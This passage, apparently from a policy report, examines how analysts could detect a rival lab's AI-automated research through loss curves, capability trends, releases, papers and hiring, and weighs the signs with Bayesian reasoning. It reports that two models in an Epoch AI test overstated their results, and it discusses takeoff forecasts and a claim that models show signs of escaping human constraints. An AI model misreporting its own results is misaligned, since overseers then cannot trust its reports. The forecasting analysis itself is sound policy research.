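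Loss can also stay flat while capabilities rise. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. The 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A spy who obtained OpenAI's loss curve in early 2025 would have missed the acceleration that reasoning models brought. In late 2026, the same curve would have suggested a sevenfold acceleration that did not appear in the capability scores.

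The recent fall in loss may have ordinary causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the pre-training problem could have let OpenAI apply that backlog of human ideas and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim certainty, but thinks this should be the default explanation.

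If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once it has caught up, whereas a steady supply of new methods from AI should keep the loss falling fast. The fast period covers less than a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI is therefore only a partial test of the outside method. An observer using capability scores would have correctly reported no new break in them, but the loss data do not show how much of OpenAI's research was being done by AI.

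Loss could still be useful for watching Chinese labs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve in December and noted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. When a Chinese developer publishes a base model's weights, an American analyst can measure the model's loss on private text without relying on the developer. The analyst would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and would still need separate tests for gains from reinforcement learning.

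### Google DeepMind's mixed signals

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

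AI was writing most of the code and a new model had beaten the trend, but by Google's account the two were largely unrelated. An outsider could easily have mistaken them for the start of an acceleration. An analyst would have avoided this mistake by waiting for a lasting change in slope and checking whether compute had grown.

Seven weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This may be consistent with the October index, since AI could be producing useful improvements that only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The situation may also have changed since October. But the interview included no revised measurement, so the October index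 remains the better evidence on pace. Both the index and the interview come from a company with commercial reasons to look advanced and political reasons to avoid looking out of control.

### Public discoveries as a proxy

If AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up fields whose results are public. METR's search of public records in August 2026 found very uneven effects. Software security accelerated the most, with several projects reporting more vulnerabilities in part of 2026 than in all of 2025.

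| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 1% |

At cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number of discoveries rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. The low share of discoveries linked to AI at Microsoft may partly reflect poor labelling, since many researchers do not say what tools they used.

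In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but struggled to measure it. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Steve Smale put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Such problems are too few and too different to give a reliable rate. The evidence became much stronger in November, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field.

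The seven records of algorithmic efficiency, where METR saw no clear acceleration, are the closest public equivalent to a lab's algorithmic progress. The record for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, isolates software gains unusually well because testers run each version on the same machine against the same opponent. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013. As of August, developers had credited a language model for only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. On CIFAR-10, a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but METR did not consider this unusually large by past standards. Progress in the nanoGPT contest became steadier from September 2025, possibly because of AI use that contestants did not mention.

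An analyst who used these algorithm records to judge Anthropic would have missed its acceleration. METR suggests several reasons why fields differ: people may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for improving chess programs, models may be better at some problems, and some fields keep better records. The most worrying possibility for a foreign analyst is that labs find better algorithms and keep them secret.

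The few internal improvements that companies have disclosed are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, made one important component of Gemini's training 23% faster, but shortened training overall by only 1%. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with launching and monitoring the training of a component that made its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Neither gain would be visible in a rival's estimate of the residual, though many such gains could add up.

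### Tests of AI doing research alone

Researchers can also test whether a model can do AI research without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

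In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits the pattern at frontier companies, where AI has so far taken over more engineering than scientific judgement.

Both tests are small. One covers a single invention and the other covers two questions. Companies have stronger models than those available to the public. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. The human method was already in those models' training data, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. Any test of this kind is useful only briefly, because the answer enters the training data soon after publication.

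METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, even though AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers there described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. An analyst who took lone agents' test failures as proof that AI was not speeding up research would have been wrong about Anthropic. Such tests are more relevant to full automation than to the speed-up from people and AI working together.

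They are also among the few tests an American agency could run on a Chinese lab's models without the lab's cooperation. If a downloadable Chinese model could reliably invent new training methods, its developer would at least have the means to automate much of its research. A failure would be weaker evidence that the developer lacked those means, because it might have a better unreleased model or, like some Chinese labs, use an American one.

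### A Chinese reading of the American lead

At least one Chinese observer has already inferred automation from the pace of progress. In a December 2026 commentary, 祁 asks why American companies have pulled ahead again after Chinese labs had narrowed the gap. The commentary discusses chip controls and tighter limits on distillation, then suggests that recursive self-improvement may matter more. 祁 argues that the best American models are now also used to build their successors, so a lead in capability could become a lead in research speed.

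祁 acknowledges in the commentary that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has claimed fully autonomous self-improvement, and that there isn't enough evidence to say a lasting difference in research speed has emerged. 祁 also says the gap may reflect the timing of releases.

Some evidence suggests that the frontier has sped up. The best Chinese model has fallen further behind the leader in points on Artificial Analysis's main index, yet it lags by only about three months. This would fit fast improvement by the leaders better than a stall at Chinese labs. But a single round of American releases in November could produce the same pattern.

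The inference from a faster frontier to self-improvement is weaker. The ranking 祁 discusses puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 62 points, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Google was this close to Anthropic even though it had reported no significant speed-up only weeks earlier. If automation were the main reason for the American lead, the gap should be much larger. More computing power is a simpler explanation for a lead that all three companies share, although automation may explain part of Anthropic's.

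祁's best evidence for self-improvement is METR's report on Anthropic rather than the ranking. The report exists because an American company gave outsiders access and let them publish their conclusions. An American analyst making the same inference about Moonshot or DeepSeek would have the rankings but no comparable study from inside the lab.

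## How far the evidence lags behind events

METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025 and finished its work at the company a year later. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored just above the range that Epoch AI's trend had predicted. Public confirmation therefore took twelve to thirteen months, even though Anthropic has disclosed more about its own automation than any other company. A government watching a more secretive rival should expect to wait at least as long.

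### From automation to a statistical result

Automation may take time to affect the pace of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's code output per engineer began to rise in 2025, and its models started improving faster that October. If automation caused the faster improvement, the delay was at most nine months.

The better methods then have to go into a model. Improvements to post-training can reach the public quickly. DeepSeek, for example, upgraded V4.1 Flash 37 days after the previous version. But improvements to pre-training need a new training run, which can take three months or more. A method that just misses the start of a three-month run could wait three months for the next one, which would take another three to produce a finished model.

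A safety review may come next. Anthropic held its first such review for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, spending 24 hours on it before giving staff wide access to the model. OpenAI now requires a similar evaluation before staff can use GPT-6 Astra and models like it. In November 2026, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving its successors (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

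The table adds up the time from a model's first internal use to its release, the time outsiders need to test it, and the time it takes for a statistical test to detect a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress.

| Stage | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation speeds up research | 0 | 9 months | Low case assumed; Anthropic in 2025 |
| New methods produce a finished model | 37 days | 6 months | DeepSeek's 2026 upgrade; a missed three-month run |
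| Review before use in research | 1 day | 14 days | Anthropic in 2026 |
| Internal use before release | 6 weeks | 15 weeks | Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 |
| Outsiders test the model | A few days | 1 month | Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 |
| Trend test detects a doubling | 10 months | 18 months | The earlier example of a release every two months |
| **Total** | **About 13 months** | **About 38 months** | |

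The high total is unlikely because it requires every stage to be slow. The low total may be a few weeks too long, since DeepSeek's 37 days already include any internal use of the upgrade. But the low total also depends on regular releases and gives only about even odds of detection.

A delay in the first stage does little harm, because a rival whose research has not yet sped up is not pulling ahead. The delay is about 13 to 29 months measured from when research speeds up, and most of it comes from the statistical test.

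Inside access removes only part of this delay. Anthropic tested its own trend in April 2026, about six months after the change. It found Mythos Preview above the trend but attributed the gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic called this way of looking for acceleration "highly noisy and backward-looking".

### Internal use before release

A new model can speed up research as soon as a company's staff have it, while outsiders can usually test it only after release.

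| Model | Earliest known date or stage | What happened next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pre-training finished | Public release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI had it but kept it secret | Public disclosure | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Mythos-class models | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5 for general use, 9 June | 15 weeks |
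| GPT-6 Astra | Safety pause, about August 2026 | Release, September | At least 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In existence by 15 July 2026 | No planned release | Open-ended |

The gaps have different starting points, so they are not strictly comparable. The first two come from *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It argued that competition had since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing and testing them, so employees no longer learned about new capabilities much earlier than anyone else.

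The 2026 cases suggest that the gap has widened again. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI paused Astra about a month before releasing it, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). Later that September, it pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1, as Hale reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

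Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 did noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not plan to release, so an unreleased model is not necessarily a hidden breakthrough.

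Outsiders learned about Model 2 from a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its information was at least a month old when it appeared. Such a report is much faster than inferring a model's existence from a trend, but it depends on a company choosing to publish.

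Automating research could widen the gap between the models a company uses for research and the ones it sells, because it gives the company a reason to hold back its best model. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies disclose this gap, since a widening gap could show how fast capabilities are advancing inside the company.

Researchers tend to expect more secrecy. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected labs to release them. One predicted that labs would keep a large base model to themselves, partly to prevent others from distilling it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy.

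Safety is now another reason to hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but the companies' delays and pauses in 2026 make the account plausible.

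The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects commercial incentives to discourage releases too. Preparing a release requires safeguards, legal work and training in skills that research does not need, such as designing slides, which slows work on the next model. The revenue from today's model also looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

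Patel also points out that a gap of constant length hides more capability as progress speeds up. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 15-week gap hides about 4 points, and at twice that pace it would hide about 8.

An unreleased model can still leave traces. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious security incidents. Such events show the minimum a lab's best model can do, but not when the model was built or how much research it is doing. A lab that wanted secrecy would also keep its proofs to itself.

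Even a spy with access to an internal model might struggle to judge how capable it is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may test internal systems less systematically than the ones they release. Anthropic did assess Model 2, but said its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legal limits on how fast AI can improve AI. Parekh puts the proposed wait before a model helps build the next one at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available during the wait. Amodei's proposal would give a rival government more time but no new evidence, while Patel's would let it test each model during that time. However, Patel would allow public versions to refuse frontier AI research, the ability a foreign analyst would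 most want to test.

Anthropic's present commitment would add little time. Häggström (2026) criticises it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. His criticism optimistically assumes that a runaway recursion would take six more generations of Claude, but six waits of 14 days still add up to only twelve weeks.

### The same gap in China

Comparable dates for Chinese labs are scarce. DeepSeek's paper on one of V4's main techniques shows that the company had the technique almost four months before outsiders could test it in a flagship model. The paper does not show when DeepSeek's staff began using V4.

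Open weights make Chinese models easier to test after release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after launching it. AI Frontiers considers this openness an advantage for American intelligence agencies, which probably have a much harder time infiltrating Chinese labs than China has infiltrating American ones. But analysts cannot tell from the weights how long a lab used a model before publishing it.

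Chinese labs have had good reasons to release models quickly. A lab behind the frontier has little to protect, because its competitors already have better models, and an open model attracts users and investors. If a Chinese lab took the lead, publishing its weights would give American companies its best research tool. The labs' current habits are therefore a poor guide to what they would do when American analysts most need to see their models.

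Some signs of change have appeared, but none shows that a lab is withholding a model to use for research. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late, but the delay is reportedly due to chips and tighter safeguards against distillation. It would be more worrying if a lab that had just caught up abruptly stopped its open releases, much as the absence of fission papers was worrying in 1942.

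Chinese analysts studying American labs seldom get model weights, but they do get system cards and risk reports with dates in them. They can use those dates to estimate how old their information about Anthropic is, while an American analyst studying DeepSeek mostly has to guess.

### Which signs arrive first

The four output-side indicators differ in how soon they could show that the pace of a rival's algorithmic progress had doubled. The estimates below are rough and measure the delay from when research speeds up.

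| Indicator | Likely lag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3 to 9 months for a silence, about a year for a change in output | A lab can stop publishing at once, but an observer has to rule out a chance gap |
| Releases | 5 to 14 months | The lab has to train and release several models before shorter gaps stand out |
| Capability residual | 13 to 29 months | The models also have to show a slope that is clearly steeper than before |
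| Hiring | A year or more, perhaps not until full automation | A lab can sideline researchers before it changes whom it recruits |

The low figure for releases assumes a 37-day update, six weeks of internal use and then eleven weeks of quick releases, like DeepSeek's in 2026. The high figure assumes ten months of training, review and internal use, followed by four one-month gaps between releases at a lab that used to release every two months.

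Papers and releases provide the earliest signs, but they are easy to misread. The residual takes longer because it requires more evidence, though the delay is shorter when the change is large. If algorithmic progress sped up tenfold, the residual could show it in 5 to 15 months, about as soon as release dates would. Hiring is slow and ambiguous, so it is the least useful for early warning.

### Progress made before the warning

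A delay in months understates the problem, because the rival is moving faster than before. The progress it makes before the warning is

progress missed = delay × research speed-up

If a rival is making algorithmic progress at double its old pace, evidence that arrives twelve months late leaves out what would have been two years of progress at the old pace. An observer who assumed the old pace would allow for only one year of it, and so would underestimate the rival's progress by the other year.

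The table applies this to larger speed-ups, using the same stages as before. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which two countries start level, the observer continues at the old pace, and the rival gains a lead worth three years of algorithmic progress.

| Rival's algorithmic progress | Delay before detection | Progress in that time, at the old rate | Time to gain a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
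| Doubles | 13 to 29 months | 2 to 5 years | 36 months |
| Triples | 9 to 21 months | 2 to 5 years | 18 months |
| Rises fivefold | 7 to 17 months | 3 to 7 years | 9 months |
| Rises tenfold | 5 to 15 months | 4 to 13 years | 4 months |

Observers detect larger accelerations sooner, but the rival still makes more progress before detection. In the low case, a tenfold acceleration takes less than half as long to detect as a doubling, yet the rival makes almost twice as much progress in that time. About three months of the low-case delay come from training, internal use and testing, so better statistics cannot remove them.

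Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how fast progress could become after full automation. In its scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress then starts at 2 to 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. The model repeatedly samples values for this initial speed-up, the returns to further research, and how much software can improve before reaching a limit.

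| Overall AI progress | Chance of fitting into a year or less | Chance of fitting into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both compute and software. Software supplied about half of recent progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take about six years' worth of software improvements.

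At the median starting speed, an outside observer would need at least about five months to detect the acceleration. In the 40% of cases where three years' worth of progress takes four months or less, even the fastest detection would come after that progress had been made. In another 20% of cases, it takes between four months and a year, and the evidence might arrive partway through, or after the end if detection is slow.

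Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. The model holds compute constant, which probably makes its estimates too slow. It also leaves out any pauses in the work to check safety. This omission may make the estimates too fast, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training for such checks.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) makes a similar forecast for the AI 2027 scenario. It starts from an AI that matches the best human coders at AI research but works much faster, and estimates that this AI would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. From there, the median forecast is about four months to an AI that outdoes the best human researchers and about a year to superintelligence. By the table's estimates, detecting the fivefold speed-up takes 7 to 17 months, so the warning would usually arrive after AI had overtaken human researchers, and possibly after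 superintelligence.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives an 80% interval for reaching superintelligence that runs from about three months after the first superhuman coder to beyond 2100. The forecast relies heavily on intuition, and a revised model came out in December 2025. Some plausible takeoffs would finish before the statistical evidence arrived, while others would leave decades to respond.

### When a warning arrives in time

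A warning is useful if

detection delay + response time < time until a response can no longer work

The response time covers checking the finding, making a decision and carrying it out. The time available depends on what the government fears. Suppose it fears that the rival will gain a three-year lead, and it needs three months to respond. If the rival's pace of algorithmic progress doubles, the warning comes 7 to 23 months before the lead is complete, which is enough time. If the pace triples, the warning may come anywhere from 9 months before the lead is complete to 3 months after. At five times the old pace, the warning comes at most 2 months before, which is too little time to respond, and at ten times it comes after the lead is complete.

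Of the four scenarios in the CSET report, the Amdahl's law scenario meets the condition most reliably, because the pace of progress rises by a limited amount and holds at the new level long enough to measure. A fizzle usually meets it too, because progress levels off before the rival's lead becomes overwhelming, though the warning may arrive after the acceleration has ended. A government that acted on such a late warning could attack a programme that had already slowed.

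In the expanding pie scenario, people stay central and the rival has not fully automated anything. Even so, if progress is five times as fast as before, the warning will probably reach the observer too late to prevent a large lead.

Observers may be unable to detect an explosion in time, either early or late. An early gain of 20% is too small to detect for years, and by the time the gain is tenfold, only a few months may be left. A long period between these stages would help. In one version of Forethought's model, software progress accelerates gradually on the way to full automation, which would give an observer something to detect before the fastest phase. A change like Anthropic's recent doubling, which came while people still supervised the work, could provide such a warning if the middle period lasts longer than the year or more needed to confirm the change.

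Toner and colleagues point out that an AI that excels at AI research may still need data and trial and error to become good at manufacturing or military planning. If so, a rival that had fully automated its research could need more time to turn the result into power. A warning that came after the automation could then be in time to prevent the consequences.

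## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Firm evidence about a rival's research may come too late to be useful, so an analyst will often have to advise a government while the signs are still weak. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much those signs should change the estimated probability that the rival has automated its AI research.

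### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a statistical test indicates that a rival's pace of progress has doubled. How far the analyst should believe this result depends on three numbers. The prior is the probability, before the test, that the pace had doubled. The detection rate is how often the test detects a real doubling. The false alarm rate is how often the test indicates a doubling when none has happened. This example assumes a prior of 10% and a detection rate of 90%, and uses the 38% false alarm rate from the simulations by Ho and colleagues.

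Imagine 1,000 rivals in this position. The pace has doubled at 100 of them, and the test catches 90. It hasn't doubled at the other 900, but the test raises a false alarm at 342. Of the 432 alarms, 90 are real:

90 / (90 + 342) = 21%

The alarm doubles the probability that the pace has doubled, but the odds are still nearly four to one against it. The probability would be 42% at the lowest false alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and 16% at the highest (54%).

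The prior matters at least as much as the quality of the test:

| Prior | False alarm rate 14% | 38% | 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Two analysts who agree completely about the test can therefore disagree about the rival, and the table shows them where the disagreement lies.

A doubling can have causes other than automation. On the further assumption that automation causes half of such doublings, the 21% falls to about 10%, with a range from 8% to 21% across the simulated false alarm rates. The probability of full automation is lower still, because pace can double while people still supervise the work, as Anthropic's roughly did. If one in five automation-driven doublings involved full automation, its probability after an alarm would be only about 2%. The 10% also excludes labs that have automated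 much of their research without speeding up, because a test of pace cannot detect them.

When the test is negative, the probability of a doubling falls from 10% to about 2%. A negative result is reassuring only if the test has had time to work. Soon after a change, when few new models have come out, the detection rate might be 50%. A positive result would then raise the probability only to 13%, and a negative result would lower it only to 8%.

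An alarm from a stricter test, with a false alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, would raise the probability to 82%. But the 2% counts only false alarms caused by chance variation in the scores. If there is also a 10% chance that the rival has added enough undetected compute to produce the same bend, the real false alarm rate is about 12% and the probability drops to 43%. Past a certain point, the analyst gains more from checking the rival's chips than from improving the statistics.

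### When several signs have one cause

For more than one sign, it is easier to work with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the pace has doubled, divided by the chance of seeing it if the pace has not. For the alarm, it is 0.90 / 0.38, or about 2.4. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 3.8, which is the same 21%.

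Suppose the rival also starts releasing models more often. Assume this happens at 60% of labs whose pace has doubled and 30% of labs whose pace has not, for a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds again gives a probability of 34%.

Multiplying the odds by 2 for the second sign would be right only if false alarms and frequent releases were unrelated. More frequent releases can make a steady pace look like an acceleration, so labs that set off false alarms are more likely than others to have shortened the gaps between their releases. If 50% of them have done so, instead of 30%, the second sign has a likelihood ratio of only 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2. The probability then rises from 21% to 24%, and multiplying by 2 overstates it by ten points.

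The error from treating related signs as independent grows with every sign added. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 10% prior to 78%. If all five had one ordinary cause, they might together provide no more evidence than a single sign, which would raise the prior only to 18%. A large investment could easily be that cause, since it buys chips, researchers and training data, which can raise scores, shorten gaps, produce more papers and increase job postings. DeepSeek raised $7 billion two months before its run of five releases in 2026. An analyst who counted the releases and a wave of recruitment as separate evidence of automation would probably be counting the effects of the same investment twice.

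An analyst can weigh each new sign by asking how likely it would be if the most plausible innocent explanation for the earlier signs were true. If the new sign would be likely under that explanation too, it adds little to the case for automation. Evidence that distinguishes between the possible causes of fast progress is therefore more useful than further evidence that progress is fast.

The next table shows how the analyst's judgement changes if, after the alarm has gone off, they see either shorter gaps or a run of original methods that competitors adopt. The assumed probability of seeing the original methods is 60% if automation doubled the pace, 20% if something else doubled it, and 10% if the pace did not double.

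| Explanation | Alarm only | Alarm and shorter gaps | Alarm and original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation doubled the pace | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| Something else doubled it | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| The pace has not doubled | 79% | 76% | 49% |

Observing original methods makes automation about three times as likely as the other causes of a doubling, while observing shorter gaps leaves them equally likely. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but original methods would remain the stronger evidence of automation under most reasonable changes to those inputs.

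### Choosing a prior

An analyst can base the prior on how often labs have doubled their pace before. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, this appeared to happen twice from 2024 to 2026, once when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and once at Anthropic in late 2025. That is two doublings in nine company-years, or 22% a year. With a prior of 22%, the same alarm would imply a probability of 40% instead of 21%.

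Nine company-years are very little data, and Chinese labs have fewer chips, so 10% is a defensible starting point but not a cautious one. The assumption that automation causes half of doublings rests on similarly little data. A new training method explains OpenAI's doubling, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's to AI, though others dispute METR's attribution.

An analyst might also adjust the prior based on what a rival says it is doing. In 2026, Chinese companies began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

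Zhipu has said the most about its plans. 每日经济新闻's newspaper report *“巨浪已来”* (2026) says that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote to staff in July about a two-year plan that includes "fully self-training". Models would generate their own training data, and would rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers no longer limited the pace. In September the company told investors how it would do this. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that the next GLM model will train in environments built by the previous one, and that AI will also produce data and improve the computing systems it runs on. About 60% of the HK$39.3 billion that Zhipu expected to raise would fund this work, along with the next model and computing infrastructure.

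Other companies have made similar statements:

- Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told policymakers and investors in March that there was already an "actionable path" to self-evolving models, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*.
- Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports.
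- Researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans", which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes as a plan for AI that improves without human intervention.

These statements are evidence of ambition but much weaker evidence of practice, and some of the same people acknowledge how far they still have to go. In September Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" existed. 第一财经's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026) describes the loop as an agent running on GLM-5.3 that did most of the work of moving a smaller model onto Chinese chips. Within two weeks, the model could handle 3.2 times as much work on the same hardware. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) adds that people still set the goals, built the systems that gave the agent feedback and reviewed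 every high-risk change, so this was AI-led work under human supervision. In 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's AI research team, calls recursive self-improvement a gimmick for now, with only partial loops working.

The absence of such statements is no better evidence. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes two Chinese organisations that were pursuing something very similar without using the term. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Qian argues that Chinese researchers often expect human-level AI to require robots that learn from the physical world, and so have little reason to describe automated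 coding as a path to it. Zhipu's fundraising suggests that this is changing, at least in what companies tell investors.

If 80% of labs that were automating their research claimed to be doing so, and 60% of labs that weren't made the same claim, a lab's claim would raise a 10% prior probability that it was automating only to 13%. As the vocabulary becomes fashionable, the two percentages will move closer together and such claims will become even weaker evidence.

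### What Qiushi's warning reveals

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later. As jacquesthibs notes, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down.

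The essay is about global governance and also criticises export controls. Nothing in it suggests that China is automating its own research, so it should barely change an American estimate of how far Chinese labs have got. It is better evidence of how Beijing might interpret events in the United States. A leadership whose journals describe an intelligence explosion as a possible threat to survival may take an American acceleration more seriously than one that regards the idea as marketing.

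### Looking slower or faster than the truth

Labs and governments know that others are watching, and they may want to seem faster or slower than they are. A rival that feared sabotage would want to look slow, and could do so by withholding its best model and most important papers while releasing ordinary upgrades on the usual schedule.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026, considers how Beijing might handle its first model as capable as Claude Mythos. In one scenario, the state keeps the real model inside the lab and government ministries while the public gets a weakened version. The four writers put the chance of this at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest estimate, points to China's history of secret strategic projects and argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Zhang thinks it is harder to hide the people involved, because China's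 leading AI researchers are few, know each other well and often have experience abroad.

Concealment mostly makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. Suppose half of the labs whose pace had doubled hid the models that would show it. The test would then sound an alarm for only 64% of labs with a doubled pace, and where the model was hidden, an alarm would be mostly luck. Concealment would lower the probability that a lab's pace had doubled only from 21% to 16% after an alarm, but would triple it from 2% to 6% when there was no alarm.

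Exaggeration is at least as common in business. Zhipu had good reason to sound ambitious when it announced its self-training plan, because it was selling new shares at HK$714, less than half the HK$1,588 it had charged in July. A listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, so the announcement deserves more weight than a speech. But the 60% share covers ordinary training and the chips that serve customers as well as self-improvement, so Zhipu could keep its promise while automating very little.

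A government might also exaggerate to deter an attack, by suggesting that its research is already too advanced or too widely spread to stop. This could instead provoke an attack if the other side's red line were automation itself.

Some indicators are much harder to fake than others.

| Indicator | Faking faster progress | Faking slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on private tests of downloadable models | Very hard, because the model has to do the work | Easy: hold back the best model |
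| Training compute | Easy to understate, which makes algorithms look better | Costly to overstate convincingly, since others can look for the chips |
| Release dates | Easy: ship small upgrades | Easy, but customers may leave |
| Papers | Easy to publish more, hard to make competitors adopt the methods | Easy: stop publishing |
| Hiring | Cheap to advertise jobs | Cheap to recruit privately, hard to hide well-known people |
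| Public statements | Almost free | Almost free |

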